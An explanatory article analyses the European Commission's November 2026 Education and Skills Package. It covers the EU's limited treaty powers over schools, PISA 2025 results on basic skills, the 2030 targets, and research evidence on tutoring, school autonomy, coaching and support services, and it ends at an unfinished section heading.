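# The European Commission's November 2026 Education and Skills Package: basic skills, teacher shortages and AI in schools

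## What the package contains and what the EU may do in education

The Education and Skills Package is a set of proposals and plans for schools and vocational training in the European Union, presented by the European Commission, the EU's executive, on 5 November 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president whose portfolio includes education and skills, argued for it, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, supported it in a statement. The Brussels Times, in *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026), listed four priorities: better results in basic skills, more use of digital tools and artificial intelligence (AI) in education, a stronger teaching profession, and updated vocational education and training (VET). In EU usage, basic skills are literacy, mathematics, science, digital skills and citizenship.

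Mînzatu started from test results, saying that "one in three of our 15-year-olds struggles with reading and mathematics," according to EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026). She called this a matter of democracy and competitiveness as well as education. Her figure matches the results of PISA 2025, the OECD's latest international test of 15-year-olds. Von der Leyen said the Commission was "backing" member states in raising standards. The EU treaties let the Commission do little more than that for schools.

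The package contains ten instruments whose legal weight varies a good deal. National ministers still have to adopt two of them. The Commission created another, a consortium for shared digital services, two days before the launch at the request of eight member states, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas* (2026), a Spanish version of the Commission's announcement. Several more depend on money from Erasmus+, the EU's funding programme for education, training, youth and sport. The umbrella text is a Communication, whose Spanish title in InfoEUROPA's *Una base educativa más sólida para todos* (2026) translates as "A stronger educational foundation for all in the age of artificial intelligence". The descriptions and dates in the table follow the Commission's own summary of the package.

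| Instrument | Legal form | Who must act | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger educational foundation for all in the age of AI | Communication, COM(2026) 770 | Commission | 5 November 2026 |
| Recommendation on reversing the decline in basic skills | Proposed Council Recommendation, COM(2026) 785 | Ministers adopt it, member states carry it out | After adoption |
| EU Teachers Agenda | Proposed Council Recommendation, COM(2026) 795 | Ministers adopt it, member states carry it out | After adoption |
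| European VET strategy 2026–2030 | Communication, COM(2026) 805 | Commission, companies, VET providers | First pilot in 2027 |
| European Digital Infrastructure Consortium on Education (EDU-EDIC) | Commission Decision | Eight founding member states | 3 November 2026 |
| European School Alliances | Erasmus+ funding | Schools and school authorities that join | 2027 |
| EU Network of Advisory and Support Services | Network, with Erasmus+ funding for 30 regional services | National and regional support services | 2027 |
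| Teacher Academies 2.0, for novice teachers and school leaders | Erasmus+ funding | Commission and the academies | 2027 |
| AI literacy outcomes, assessment guidance and AI Literacy Certificate | Commission guidance and a pilot | Commission | Pilot in school year 2027/28 |
| European Healthy Screens Pledge | Pledge | Commission, which has yet to propose it | No date announced |

Two entries in the table are Communications, which are statements of the Commission's own policy. Nobody votes on them, and they create no duties for governments.

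### What the treaties allow

Member states run their own schools. They write the curriculum, train and employ the teachers, and decide how long the school day lasts. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) protects that arrangement in Article 165 for education in general and Article 166 for vocational training. On 24 November 2026, less than three weeks after it launched the package, the Commission restated the division of labour in its *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026). Member states are responsible for the content of teaching and the organisation of their systems, while the Commission supports quality, encourages countries to cooperate and helps them learn from one another.

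Article 165 also rules out any harmonisation of national education laws. In many other fields, from food labelling to bank supervision, a large enough majority of governments can agree on a rule that binds all of them. In education, even if every minister in the Council wanted compulsory tutoring for weak readers or a common AI exam at 15, they could not write it into EU law. The EU can only offer money, advice, and joint projects that governments choose to enter. Each item in the table is one or more of these.

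The European Commission's *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, which outlined the plans in July, proposed a separate legal basis for the teachers' strand. It combines Article 292, which lets the Council issue recommendations, with two points of Article 153, on working conditions and on equality between men and women at work. The Commission probably included Article 153 because a text about workloads and careers deals with employment at least as much as with teaching. Article 153 adds little power, however, because it excludes pay. The EU cannot set teachers' salaries, although ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, put attractive salaries first when it told the Commission what teachers need.

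### What a Council Recommendation is

A Council Recommendation is a non-binding request to member states. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from all the member states meet, adopts it on a proposal from the Commission. A government that ignores a recommendation faces no legal penalty, whereas one that ignores a directive may be taken to the EU's Court of Justice.

Both texts in the package are still proposals, and Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) noted on the day of the launch that they await adoption. A recent example of an adopted text of this kind is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), which ministers adopted on 9 March. It appeared four days later in the C series of the EU's Official Journal, which carries information and notices, rather than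 the L series, which carries laws. It rests on the treaty's employment chapter rather than the education articles but, like a recommendation based on those articles, it is not binding.

In its July outline, the Commission said it expected the package to raise awareness of problems in school education, make the subject a higher political priority, and encourage countries to develop and exchange good practice. In the medium term it hoped for policies based more firmly on evidence, and only in the longer term for fewer low achievers and fewer vacant teaching posts. It named education policymakers as the primary beneficiaries, while pupils, teachers and schools would benefit "ultimately", through better support. Many steps lie between the package and those later benefits, and national governments control most of them.

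The non-binding form also explains why the Commission made no impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options and estimates their costs and effects. It argued that the package adds nothing to the EU's regulatory powers and binds no member state, so the size of any impact depends on what member states decide to do. This is sound enough as a reading of procedure, but less satisfying as a reason not to estimate the costs and benefits. The Commission wants governments to direct reforms and investment towards basic skills, and any government that agrees will be spending money. Ministers who must vote on the texts could use an estimate of how much, and of what they might get for it. The lack of an estimate is more awkward because the Commission wrote in the same outline that current measures to raise basic skills are fragmented, with "limited evidence of what works".

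### From the Union of Skills to the package

The package grew out of the Union of Skills, a strategy that the Commission published on 5 March 2025. The strategy has four strands: giving people a solid educational foundation, retraining the workforce, making it easier to take skills across borders, and attracting talent to Europe and keeping it there. School belongs to the first. *The Union of Skills* (2025) called the fall in young people's basic skills "a ticking bomb" for education systems and the economy, while recognising that member states have the primary role in dealing with it. Mînzatu used similar economic language in her November 2026 remark about competitiveness.

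Alongside the strategy, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Basic Skills* (2025), a list of projects to address concerns about schools. According to a Commission factsheet, it would pilot a support scheme with interested member states, based on early intervention and individual help for pupils. It would also test mentoring for new teachers by 2026, send volunteers to tutor children and adults who had fallen behind, and launch a literacy coalition of governments, businesses and libraries. These projects were pilots and partnerships, whereas in the November package the Commission asks ministers to commit, at least politically, to addressing the same concerns.

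Before drafting the final texts, the Commission held a call for evidence. It publishes a short outline of the problem as it sees it and the measures it is considering, and anyone may comment through its "Have Your Say" website in any of the EU's 24 official languages. The call ran from 30 July to 8 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (2026). Much of that period fell in the school holidays, an inconvenient time to consult teachers. The Commission wrote the outline before it had the PISA 2025 results, which it expected in September. It decided against a full public consultation because, in its view, none of the planned texts required an impact assessment.

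The Commission named three problems in the outline: the decline in basic skills, growing teacher shortages, and the lack of what it called digitally sovereign infrastructure in education. The third problem concerns European schools' heavy reliance on non-EU companies for cloud hosting, learning platforms and AI tools. In the Commission's view, this ties schools to particular suppliers and makes it harder to manage pupils' data responsibly.

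In July, the Commission planned a Communication, possibly two Council Recommendations, and a Decision to set up the consortium. The November package includes all of them. ETUCE, which represents 4.9 million teachers and other education staff, had argued that the Teachers Agenda should be the cornerstone of the package. It is instead one of four priorities, though it is also one of only two parts that ministers will vote on.

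The package's titles have changed more than its legal forms. In July the working title was "Education Package 2040 Roadmap: Quality Education for All, Basic Skills, Teachers and Digital Education", and the Commission promised a long-term vision. The main Communication's title no longer mentions 2040 and now refers to the age of AI. The new title may not reflect a new plan, but the start dates that the Commission announced all fall in the next two years, and its furthest stated ambition, 100 School Alliances a year, belongs to the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The working title of the proposal on basic skills ended in "connecting schools and learning together". The final title, which appears in InfoEUROPA's *Propuesta revertir el deterioro de las competencias básicas* (2026), is about how to reverse the decline in those skills, a goal against which ministers can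 be judged. The other proposal's title changed only from "attractive teaching careers" to an attractive teaching profession, the wording in InfoEUROPA's *Propuesta Agenda de la UE para el profesorado* (2026).

The package's digital strand grew between July and November. At first the Commission wrote mainly about infrastructure, and promised in general terms to help roll out AI literacy and to make online safety and wellbeing core elements of education. By November it had added two measures aimed at pupils and parents, the AI Literacy Certificate and the Healthy Screens Pledge.

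### The vocational strategy

Vocational training was the largest addition. In July it had no separate strand and came up mostly as one of the fields short of teachers. A European Union (2026) brochure from March still listed the vocational strategy and the education package as separate upcoming initiatives. The Commission then presented them together, which is why the package's name includes "and Skills". The strategy is still a separate document, a Communication for 2026 to 2030 (InfoEUROPA, *Estrategia europea de educación 2026-2030*, 2026).

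The strategy has three main projects, with a large role for employers. A European Sectoral Training Accelerator will offer short training modules that vocational schools can add to their national programmes. The Commission wants to develop these with industry partners under shared quality standards, and a pilot starts in 2027. From 2028, business partnerships will let companies and vocational institutions set up new training centres together, mainly to benefit small and medium-sized firms. An EU mobility marketplace will help learners and apprentices find training abroad. According to Xinhua, the strategy will support training in sectors that are short of workers, including energy, manufacturing, healthcare and construction. The Commission had explained this choice in the Union of Skills, noting that about two thirds of the occupations with the most widespread shortages in the EU are crafts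 that people typically enter through vocational training. The division of powers is the same as for schools, so under Article 166 the EU cannot require vocational schools to use the new modules or stop them from doing so.

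## What PISA 2025 shows about basic skills

Mînzatu's figure of one in three comes from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which the OECD has run since 2000. PISA supplies most of the evidence that basic skills in Europe are declining, and the EU uses it to measure progress towards its 2030 targets. Her wording was slightly loose, because fewer than one in three pupils struggle with both mathematics and reading. About a third of the EU's 15-year-olds fall short in mathematics and a little under a third in reading, but these are not all the same pupils.

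### How the test works

More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the PISA test in 2025. The OECD tests a sample in each country, and according to its *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), those pupils represent about 33 million 15-year-olds. Only pupils in seventh grade or above are eligible, so PISA misses teenagers who have left school or fallen several years behind. The OECD also limits how many pupils a country or region may exclude. Its 2025 report omits Catalonia, which went over the limit, according to Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* (2026).

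PISA scores have no upper limit. The OECD set the scale so that the average was 500, but its members now average 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The scale is divided into levels, and the important one for EU policy is Level 2, which begins at 410 points in science. The OECD treats Level 2 as the minimum for taking part in modern life and calls pupils who score below it low performers, while the Commission uses the term underachievement. In science, pupils below Level 2 may recognise a familiar explanation among a few options, while those at Level 2 can also pick out the evidence in a graph that supports a claim.

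The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that low performers in the other subjects struggle to understand simple texts or to relate a number of units to a price. Pupils below Level 2 cannot reliably answer Level 2 questions like these two, which the OECD released from earlier rounds. In the mathematics question, a girl cycles 4 kilometres in ten minutes and then 2 kilometres in five, and pupils have to see that her average speed was the same on both stretches. In the reading question, a woman has given blood twice in the past year, and pupils have to search a short notice for the condition on which she may give it again.

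The OECD tests samples of students, so every score has a margin of error and a small gap between two countries may be due to chance. Germany's science score of 486, for example, is statistically indistinguishable from those of eleven other EU countries, which range from 478 in Denmark to 490 in Czechia and Belgium, so ranking these twelve countries would mean very little.

### The EU results

The Commission published its own analysis of the EU results on 5 October 2026. The table compares its figures, from The Brussels Times' *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school* (2026), with those for 2022, from Agence Europe's *Results of 2022 PISA study confront EU with twin challenge* and *‘Education and Training Monitor 2024’, learning about sustainability and basic skills*. Top performers are pupils at Level 5 or above.

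| Subject | Below Level 2 in 2022 | Below Level 2 in 2025 | Change (percentage points) | Top performers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.5% | 33.9% | +4.4 | 6.8% |
| Reading | 26.2% | 31.3% | +5.1 | 4.8% |
| Science | 24.2% | 25.9% | +1.7 | 6.4% |

Mathematics has the most low performers, but reading deteriorated faster. The rise in science is small and should be interpreted with some caution. Across 35 OECD countries, the share of low performers in science rose by 1.2 points over the same period, a change that was not statistically significant.

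The decline began well before 2022. On average across the OECD, science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics held steady until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of low performers grew by about ten percentage points in reading, nine in mathematics and three in science. The OECD estimates that reading and mathematics scores both fell over the decade in all 26 EU countries with comparable data, which is every member state except Cyprus. The Netherlands, Slovenia and Finland each lost more than 50 points in reading. These are very large falls, since pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, although the OECD advises against converting points into years because the pace of learning differs so much between countries.

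Slovakia is the only EU country with comparable results whose reading score did not drop between 2022 and 2025, and its science score rose by 13 points. At the other extreme, Latvia's reading score fell by 45 points over the same period.

Results also differ widely between countries. Estonia scored 527 in science and Cyprus 411. Estonia is the only EU country where fewer than 15% of pupils are low performers in science. In Romania, 52% of pupils are below the minimum level in mathematics, 48% in reading and 46% in science, according to Mediafax's *Premieră alarmantă la testele PISA* (2026). Scores have fallen even in strong systems. Ireland has the best readers in the EU, according to *New PISA results for Ireland show more students are struggling with reading* (2026) by NALA, the Irish adult literacy agency, but its reading score fell by 16 points.

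The best way to reach low performers depends on how they are spread across schools. In Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands, at least half of the variation in science scores is between schools, so low performers are concentrated in particular schools. In Finland, less than a tenth of the variation is between schools, so a programme aimed at struggling schools would miss most low performers.

Family background makes a large difference everywhere. According to The Brussels Times, disadvantaged pupils in the EU are about four times as likely as advantaged pupils to underachieve in science, while advantaged pupils are about eight times as likely to be top performers. The underachievement gap is wider in the EU than across the OECD, where an average of 37% of disadvantaged pupils and 12% of advantaged pupils are low performers.

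Across the OECD, the reading gap between socio-economically advantaged and disadvantaged pupils narrowed between 2022 and 2025, but only because advantaged pupils' scores fell more. They lost 20 points, while disadvantaged pupils lost 4.

Pupils with low scores at 15 can still improve later. The OECD compared pupils who took PISA in 2009 with adults from the same birth years who later took its adult skills survey. By about age 30, literacy had improved in countries including Germany, Sweden and Finland, but had not changed significantly in Italy or Spain. The comparison is rough, because the surveys differ and test different people, but it suggests that what happens after compulsory school also affects literacy.

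### Digital skills and civic knowledge

PISA's three core subjects do not cover digital skills or citizenship, two of the EU's five basic skills. For these, the EU relies on two surveys of eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14) run by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement. In the 2023 International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), about 43% of pupils in the participating EU countries lacked basic digital skills. The latest International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), in 2022, found that civic knowledge had fallen since the previous round. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2026), national ministers cited both surveys as evidence of decline.

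PISA 2025 also included a new test of computational problem solving, in which pupils build simple programs and models with the help of tutorials and feedback. The OECD (2026) reported that almost two thirds of pupils across the OECD reached its benchmark level on this test, but only half of pupils reached both that level and the minimum in reading, mathematics and science. Pupils can evidently be competent with digital tools and still lack the basics in another subject, which is a reason not to treat digital skills as a substitute for the older ones. The full results are due in May 2027.

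### The 2030 targets

Ministers approved the resolution on 29 June 2026, ten weeks before the OECD published PISA 2025. They kept the existing target that by 2030 fewer than 15% of 15-year-olds should be low performers in each subject, and set the same limit for eighth-graders' digital skills. Under the excellence target, at least 12% of pupils should be top performers in each PISA subject. Under the equity target, at least 25% of pupils in the most disadvantaged quarter should reach Level 4 in at least one subject. The equity target is sensibly designed, since a country cannot meet it by letting its advantaged pupils do worse. Civic knowledge has no target yet, but the Commission is working on an indicator.

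The EU is a long way from the 15% target. Its share of low performers would have to fall by 18.9 percentage points in mathematics, 16.3 in reading and 10.9 in science. In mathematics, the share rose by 4.4 points in three years. Even in science, where the gap is smallest, the largest improvement by any EU country between 2022 and 2025 was Slovakia's cut of 4.1 points. The EU as a whole would need more than twice that, and some countries are still getting worse.

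The excellence target looks no closer. To meet it, the share of top performers in reading would have to rise to two and a half times its present level. In 2025, no EU country reached a 12% share of top performers in reading or science, and only two did in mathematics.

The timetable makes this harder. PISA is moving from a three-year to a four-year cycle, according to the American education news site K-12 Dive, so the next round, the only one before the deadline, should fall in 2029. If the OECD takes as long to publish the results as it did this time, they will arrive in autumn 2030, the year the Commission must deliver its final report on the current framework. The pupils who sit that test were already 12 or 13 when the Commission presented the package, and because many of its measures start only in 2027, they will have had at most two years of extra help. Children who started school in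 2026 will not turn 15 until the mid-2030s.

The EU will almost certainly miss the 15% target, and the 2029 results will be a poor test of whether the package works. No single government will be accountable for the miss, because in the resolution ministers described the targets as averages for member states to reach collectively and only invited each country to consider setting its own.

### Why scores have fallen

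The OECD checked whether changes to the test could explain the decline and concluded that this was unlikely. Its analysis of causes focuses on reading, where scores fell most.

Lower effort may explain part of the decline. PISA has no consequences for the pupils who take it, and in most countries they reported trying less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Scores fell more in the later parts of the reading test than in the early ones. The share of "hasty readers", who answer simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives 9% for 2025, which is still a marked increase. But if lower effort were the whole explanation, science scores should have fallen along with reading scores, and on average they held steady. Effort is also hard to separate from skill, since a teenager who gives up on a long text in a test may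 well do the same with a contract or a set of instructions.

Pupils have lost the most ground on long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, success rates fell especially on tasks where pupils had to evaluate a text or combine information from several places, and least where they only had to find one fact. This fits the view that teenagers read less, and read differently, than they used to. Between 2009 and 2018, pupils' enjoyment of reading declined and they read fewer novels and newspapers. In 2018, pupils who read fiction and longer texts for school scored higher, even after the OECD accounted for social background.

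Many people blame phones and other devices for the change in reading habits. Reading scores did begin to fall after 2012, as personal devices spread. More pupils now spend over an hour a day on social networks or video games than in 2022, and 28% say that devices distract their classmates in most or all science lessons. These findings do not prove that screens lowered the scores, and the OECD does not say they do. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, also blames pupils' use of AI, but chatbots became popular only after reading scores had been falling for a decade.

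The pandemic better explains the decline in mathematics, where scores fell sharply only after 2018. Pupils in the 2025 round were 10 or 11 when schools closed. Yet the length of closures does not predict changes in reading scores between 2022 and 2025. Sweden kept its schools open in the first months of the pandemic and still lost about 21 points, while Costa Rica closed them for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. The pupils tested in 2022 had also been through the closures, so some of the damage would already have been in their scores, which weakens this evidence. When the 2022 scores came out, the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, said that "COVID probably played some role but I would not overrate it", The Express Tribune reported.

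A lasting rise in student absence may have done more harm than the school closures. According to the OECD, the share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once a fortnight rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023 in the average OECD country.

Changing pupil intake is probably the weakest of the common explanations for the decline. Head teachers report more refugees, more pupils who speak another language at home and more with special needs. But the OECD found that changes in the make-up of the student body do not explain the overall decline, and the 20-point drop in reading among advantaged pupils supports this finding. Diverse classes may still be harder to teach where schools lack language support or specialist staff.

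The evidence on teachers is mostly indirect. Lower secondary teachers spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. The share of pupils who say their science teacher keeps explaining until the class understands has fallen since 2015, and countries where it fell tended to do worse in science. In 2022, results also tended to be poorer where schools reported teacher shortages. But struggling schools may find it harder to recruit, so shortages could be a result of low achievement as well as a cause.

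The same difficulty affects nearly all of PISA's evidence on causes. Each round tests a different group of pupils once, and the OECD then compares their scores with what they and their head teachers say in questionnaires. One of the strongest links it found is that reading scores fell furthest in countries where more pupils reported threats from other students (a correlation of −0.63, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Threats may disrupt learning, failing pupils may become more aggressive, or another change may cause both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same children over several years, or run trials in which some schools change a practice and others do not.

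The OECD concludes that many small forces acted together. That is plausible, but so broad that almost any pattern of results would fit it. The European Commission's expert network assessed the strength of the evidence for possible causes in *Mapping evidence of decline in basic skills and potential contributing factors* (2025). PISA is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but it cannot show a minister whether paying for tutors, restricting phones or hiring more teachers would do most to put it right.

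## The proposed recommendation on basic skills and support for schools

According to EUbusiness, the Commission's proposed Council Recommendation on reversing the decline in basic skills asks member states to direct reforms and money at better results in these skills, give schools and teachers more autonomy, base teaching more firmly on research, and give individual schools more help. PISA cannot show ministers which remedy to choose, but two decades of trials and studies of school reform offer some guidance and are the best available check on the proposal.

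Those requests are so broad that most education ministers could say they already meet them. The European Commission was more concrete in its July call for evidence, promising to help countries with "acceleration measures" such as tutoring, evidence-based teaching, teacher education and digital tools. It wanted a particular focus on disadvantaged pupils, including migrants, Roma, people with disabilities and those in poorer areas. Besides Erasmus+, it named the European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main fund for jobs and social inclusion, as a source of funding.

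Ministers in the Council of the European Union have already acknowledged that basic skills have got worse, even though fewer pupils now leave school early. In November 2022 they adopted a recommendation called Pathways to School Success, which asked governments for strategies against low achievement in basic skills, but the 2025 scores still fell. If the new recommendation does better, it will probably be because of the practical help that comes with it.

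Researchers usually report the effect of a school programme in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD lifts an average pupil past about 4% of their peers, and a gain of 0.37 SD past about 14%. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 large randomised trials in Britain and the United States and found an average effect of 0.06 SD, so even a gain of 0.1 SD is above average.

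### Tutoring

Tutoring has the strongest evidence of anything on the Commission's July list. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomised trials from high-income countries and found an average gain of 0.37 SD. Teachers and trained assistants got better results than volunteers and parents, and sessions during the school day worked better than after-school sessions. Effects also tended to be larger for younger children, which is a drawback for a policy that the EU will judge by the scores of 15-year-olds.

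Tutoring can still help teenagers. *Not Too Late* (Guryan et al., 2023) reports two large trials in Chicago in which secondary pupils had a daily mathematics lesson with one tutor for every two pupils. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 SD. Using tutors who were not qualified teachers kept costs down, but the programme still cost roughly $4,000 per pupil per year.

A Spanish trial is closer to what a European ministry might try. *Online tutoring works*, by Lucas Gortazar, Claudia Hupkau and Antonio Roldán-Monés (2024), tested eight weeks of online mathematics tutoring for disadvantaged pupils aged 12 to 15. Qualified teachers taught the pupils two at a time, three times a week. Test scores rose by 0.26 SD, and fewer pupils had to repeat the year. However, the trial had only a few hundred pupils, and the effects of small tutoring programmes have tended to shrink when governments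 expand them.

Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) measured that shrinkage in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* In the trials that most resembled a large public programme and used standardised tests as the outcome, effects were only a third to a half as large as in the full set of 265 randomised trials. In Nashville, where the school district ran its own programme for several thousand pupils, Kraft and other colleagues found gains of less than 0.1 SD in reading and none in mathematics. A research team can choose its tutors and chase missed sessions, while a ministry has to recruit thousands of tutors at once and schools have to fit them into the timetable.

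The government launched England's National Tutoring Programme in November 2020 to make up for learning lost in the pandemic, and spent about £1 billion on it before closing it in 2024. A standard course was 15 hours, a small fraction of what the Chicago pupils had. At first schools could use approved tutoring companies or take on a full-time mentor, and from the second year they could also organise tutoring with their own staff.

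The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which evaluated the programme, could not run a randomised trial, so it compared participating schools with similar ones. It found no clear effect on attainment in the first year. In the second year, it found small gains, of about a month's progress at most, from tutoring that schools organised themselves, and little or nothing from tutoring by companies and mentors. These results probably understate the benefit to the pupils who were tutored, because the averages included many pupils who were not. But the programme itself also fell short, because schools gave many of the places to pupils who were not disadvantaged.

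By a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve, if every 15-year-old in the EU who underachieves in mathematics received tutoring with the full effect of 0.37 SD, the share of low performers would fall from 33.9% to about 22%, still well above the 15% target. With an effect of 0.1 SD, which is closer to what large programmes achieve, it would fall to about 30%. Tutoring would be worthwhile in either case, but it could not plausibly meet the target alone.

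It would also be expensive. The European Commission counted 18 million underachieving pupils in Europe when it launched its 2025 plan. In 2021 the English government put the cost of a 15-hour course at £270. At that price, one course for each of those pupils would cost more than €5 billion. That is about as much as the entire Erasmus+ budget for 2027, which covers every kind of education, youth work and sport (European Commission, *Over €5.3 billion for wider opportunities under Erasmus+ 2027 call*, 2026). National budgets would have to pay for nearly all of the courses.

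Software is much cheaper per pupil, which is a large part of the appeal of AI tutors. Research on older digital tools gives some grounds for hope. In *Upgrading Education with Technology*, Maya Escueta and colleagues (2020) reviewed the experimental evidence and found that programs which adapt exercises to the pupil often raise scores, especially in mathematics, but that giving pupils computers or internet access does little to raise them.

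### Money and autonomy

The request to target investment at basic skills is sensible, though the record of extra money for struggling schools is uneven. Kirabo Jackson and Claire Mackevicius (2024), in *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?*, combined American studies and estimated that an extra $1,000 per pupil, sustained for four years, raises test scores by about 0.03 SD. European results have been less encouraging. When the Netherlands gave additional money for staff and computers to schools where at least 70% of pupils were disadvantaged, Edwin Leuven and colleagues (2007) compared schools just above and just below the threshold and found no improvement. In France, Roland Bénabou, Francis Kramarz and Corinne Prost (2009) reached a similar verdict on the first priority education zones, in an article subtitled *Much Ado About Nothing?*

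The EU has funded a scheme of this kind in southern Italy, where the European Social Fund paid for extra lessons for selected classes in lower secondary schools. Erich Battistin and Elena Meroni (2016), in *Should we increase instruction time in low achieving schools?*, compared those classes with earlier year groups and with classes that got no extra lessons. Mathematics scores rose among the most disadvantaged pupils. In language, some schools gave the extra activities to their best pupils, and the scores of those pupils' classmates fell. Because the effects depended on who got the lessons, ministers would do well to write the targeting rules into the recommendation instead of leaving them to each school.

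That advice runs against the Commission's second request, for more autonomy. The best-known study of how autonomy affects achievement, *Does school autonomy make sense everywhere?* by Eric Hanushek, Susanne Link and Ludger Woessmann (2013), used PISA results for more than a million pupils in 42 countries between 2000 and 2009. Countries with autonomous schools differ from others in many ways, so the study tested whether scores within each country rose or fell as more schools gained control over courses, staff and budgets. Autonomy raised achievement in developed and high-performing countries but lowered it in developing and low-performing ones. The decline was clearest where schools gained control over what they taught.

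Their explanation is that autonomy lets a school use knowledge that a ministry lacks, but also lets a badly run school make its own decisions. The method cannot fully rule out the effects of other reforms that a country made at the same time. Still, the pattern is a problem for a recommendation addressed to all 27 member states. Every EU country is now rich enough that autonomy should help, but the countries with the most low performers, such as Romania and Bulgaria, perform more like those where it did harm.

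Later research makes autonomy look less promising even in rich countries. England converted thousands of state schools into academies, which run themselves outside local authority control. Andrew Eyles and Stephen Machin (2019) found clear gains in the first academies. These had been failing secondary schools, and besides autonomy they usually got an outside sponsor and often a new head. *Unexpected school reform* (Eyles, Machin and Sandra McNally, 2017) found no gains in primary schools that converted after 2010, when the government opened the scheme to schools that were already doing well. The gains in the first group may have come more from new management than from autonomy.

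Natalie Irmert and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Schools, Achievement and Segregation*, followed 15 countries over 16 years and compared grade levels in which more or fewer pupils attended publicly funded but independently run schools. They found no effect on average achievement, but pupils from advantaged homes did better and immigrant pupils did worse. The Commission may only want to give ordinary state schools a little more say over their timetables, which would leave them less independent than the schools in the study. But a policy meant to help disadvantaged pupils should not rely on a reform with these results.

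### Getting evidence into classrooms

Autonomy also complicates the third request, for evidence-based practice, because schools that choose their own methods can ignore the research. The Commission admitted in July that evidence of what works was limited. It wants stronger links between policy, research and teaching, but whether those links help depends on what schools receive.

In one of the largest education trials ever run, researchers in England sent thousands of primary schools research summaries and other materials on teaching literacy. Some schools also got invitations to events or other light support. Pippa Lord and colleagues (2017) found that none of the approaches in this "Literacy Octopus" trial improved pupils' results. Posting a digest of good practice on an EU website would presumably do no better.

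Coaching, in which an expert observes a teacher's lessons and gives regular feedback, has a better record. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan, 2018) pooled 60 studies with experimental or similar designs. Coaching raised pupils' scores by 0.18 SD on average, though most of the evidence came from literacy programmes for young children in the United States. As with tutoring, large programmes had only a fraction of the effect of small ones.

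### The advisory network and the 30 regional services

Coaches need an organisation to employ them and send them to schools, and the package might help most with this. From 2027, an EU Network of Advisory and Support Services will connect the national and regional bodies that advise schools. Erasmus+ will also help launch 30 regional services. Both are to give practical support on leadership, wellbeing, digital and AI readiness, and cooperation with parents.

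When the Commission described the services, it did not say who would staff them or how a school would qualify for help. Most of the network's staff will presumably come from existing services. Ireland's Oide, for instance, trains and advises schools largely through teachers on secondment, and in Flanders the main school networks have their own advisers. New regional services would have to recruit from the same experienced teachers and heads, at a time when schools are short of both. The 2025 action plan also suggested specialist roles such as school mediators and home-school liaison officers, according to EASPD's *The Union of Skills must ensure equal opportunities for all*, a response from the European association of disability service providers. Those jobs would suit a service that works with parents, and they would not take teachers out of classrooms.

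Judging by the announced topics, an adviser could work with a struggling school's head on running the school, help staff with pupils' wellbeing, plan the use of devices and AI, and improve contact with families. The topics do not include the teaching of reading or mathematics, a strange omission for a service meant to reverse a decline in both, although a regional service could choose to add it.

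Evidence from France suggests that the gap matters. In *Getting Parents Involved*, Francesco Avvisati and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial in middle schools in a deprived district near Paris, where schools invited parents to a short series of meetings about helping their children. Parents became more involved, and pupils skipped fewer classes and behaved better, with effects of around 0.15 SD, but their test scores did not improve. Better attendance is valuable in itself and may raise scores over more than one school year, but a service that works only on the conditions around teaching is unlikely to raise PISA scores much.

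The broader research on improving weak schools comes mainly from the United States, where the federal government has funded several rounds of such efforts. In *Improving Low-Performing Schools*, Beth Schueler and colleagues (2022) combined 67 studies of these policies and found an average gain of about 0.06 standard deviations in mathematics and no gain in English on the main state tests. Programmes that added teaching time or replaced some of the teachers did better. Extra money alone did not guarantee improvement. The School Improvement Grants programme offered schools up to $2 million a year for three years, but when Lisa Dragoset and colleagues (2017) compared schools just inside and just outside the eligibility rules, they found no significant effect on test scores or graduation.

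No European adviser will have the power to replace a school's staff or a budget close to $2 million, so those averages probably overstate what the network could do. The network would also be small. The EU has more than 240 regions of the size it uses for regional funding, so 30 services could cover about one in eight if each served a single region. Dividing the 18 million underachieving pupils equally among the services would give each one 600,000. The 30 services make more sense as a trial than as a remedy. With more eligible regions than places, the Commission could choose among the applicants by lottery and compare the results, which would produce the evidence it says is missing. It would have to decide to do this before the services open in 2027.

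### What became of the Basic Skills Support Scheme

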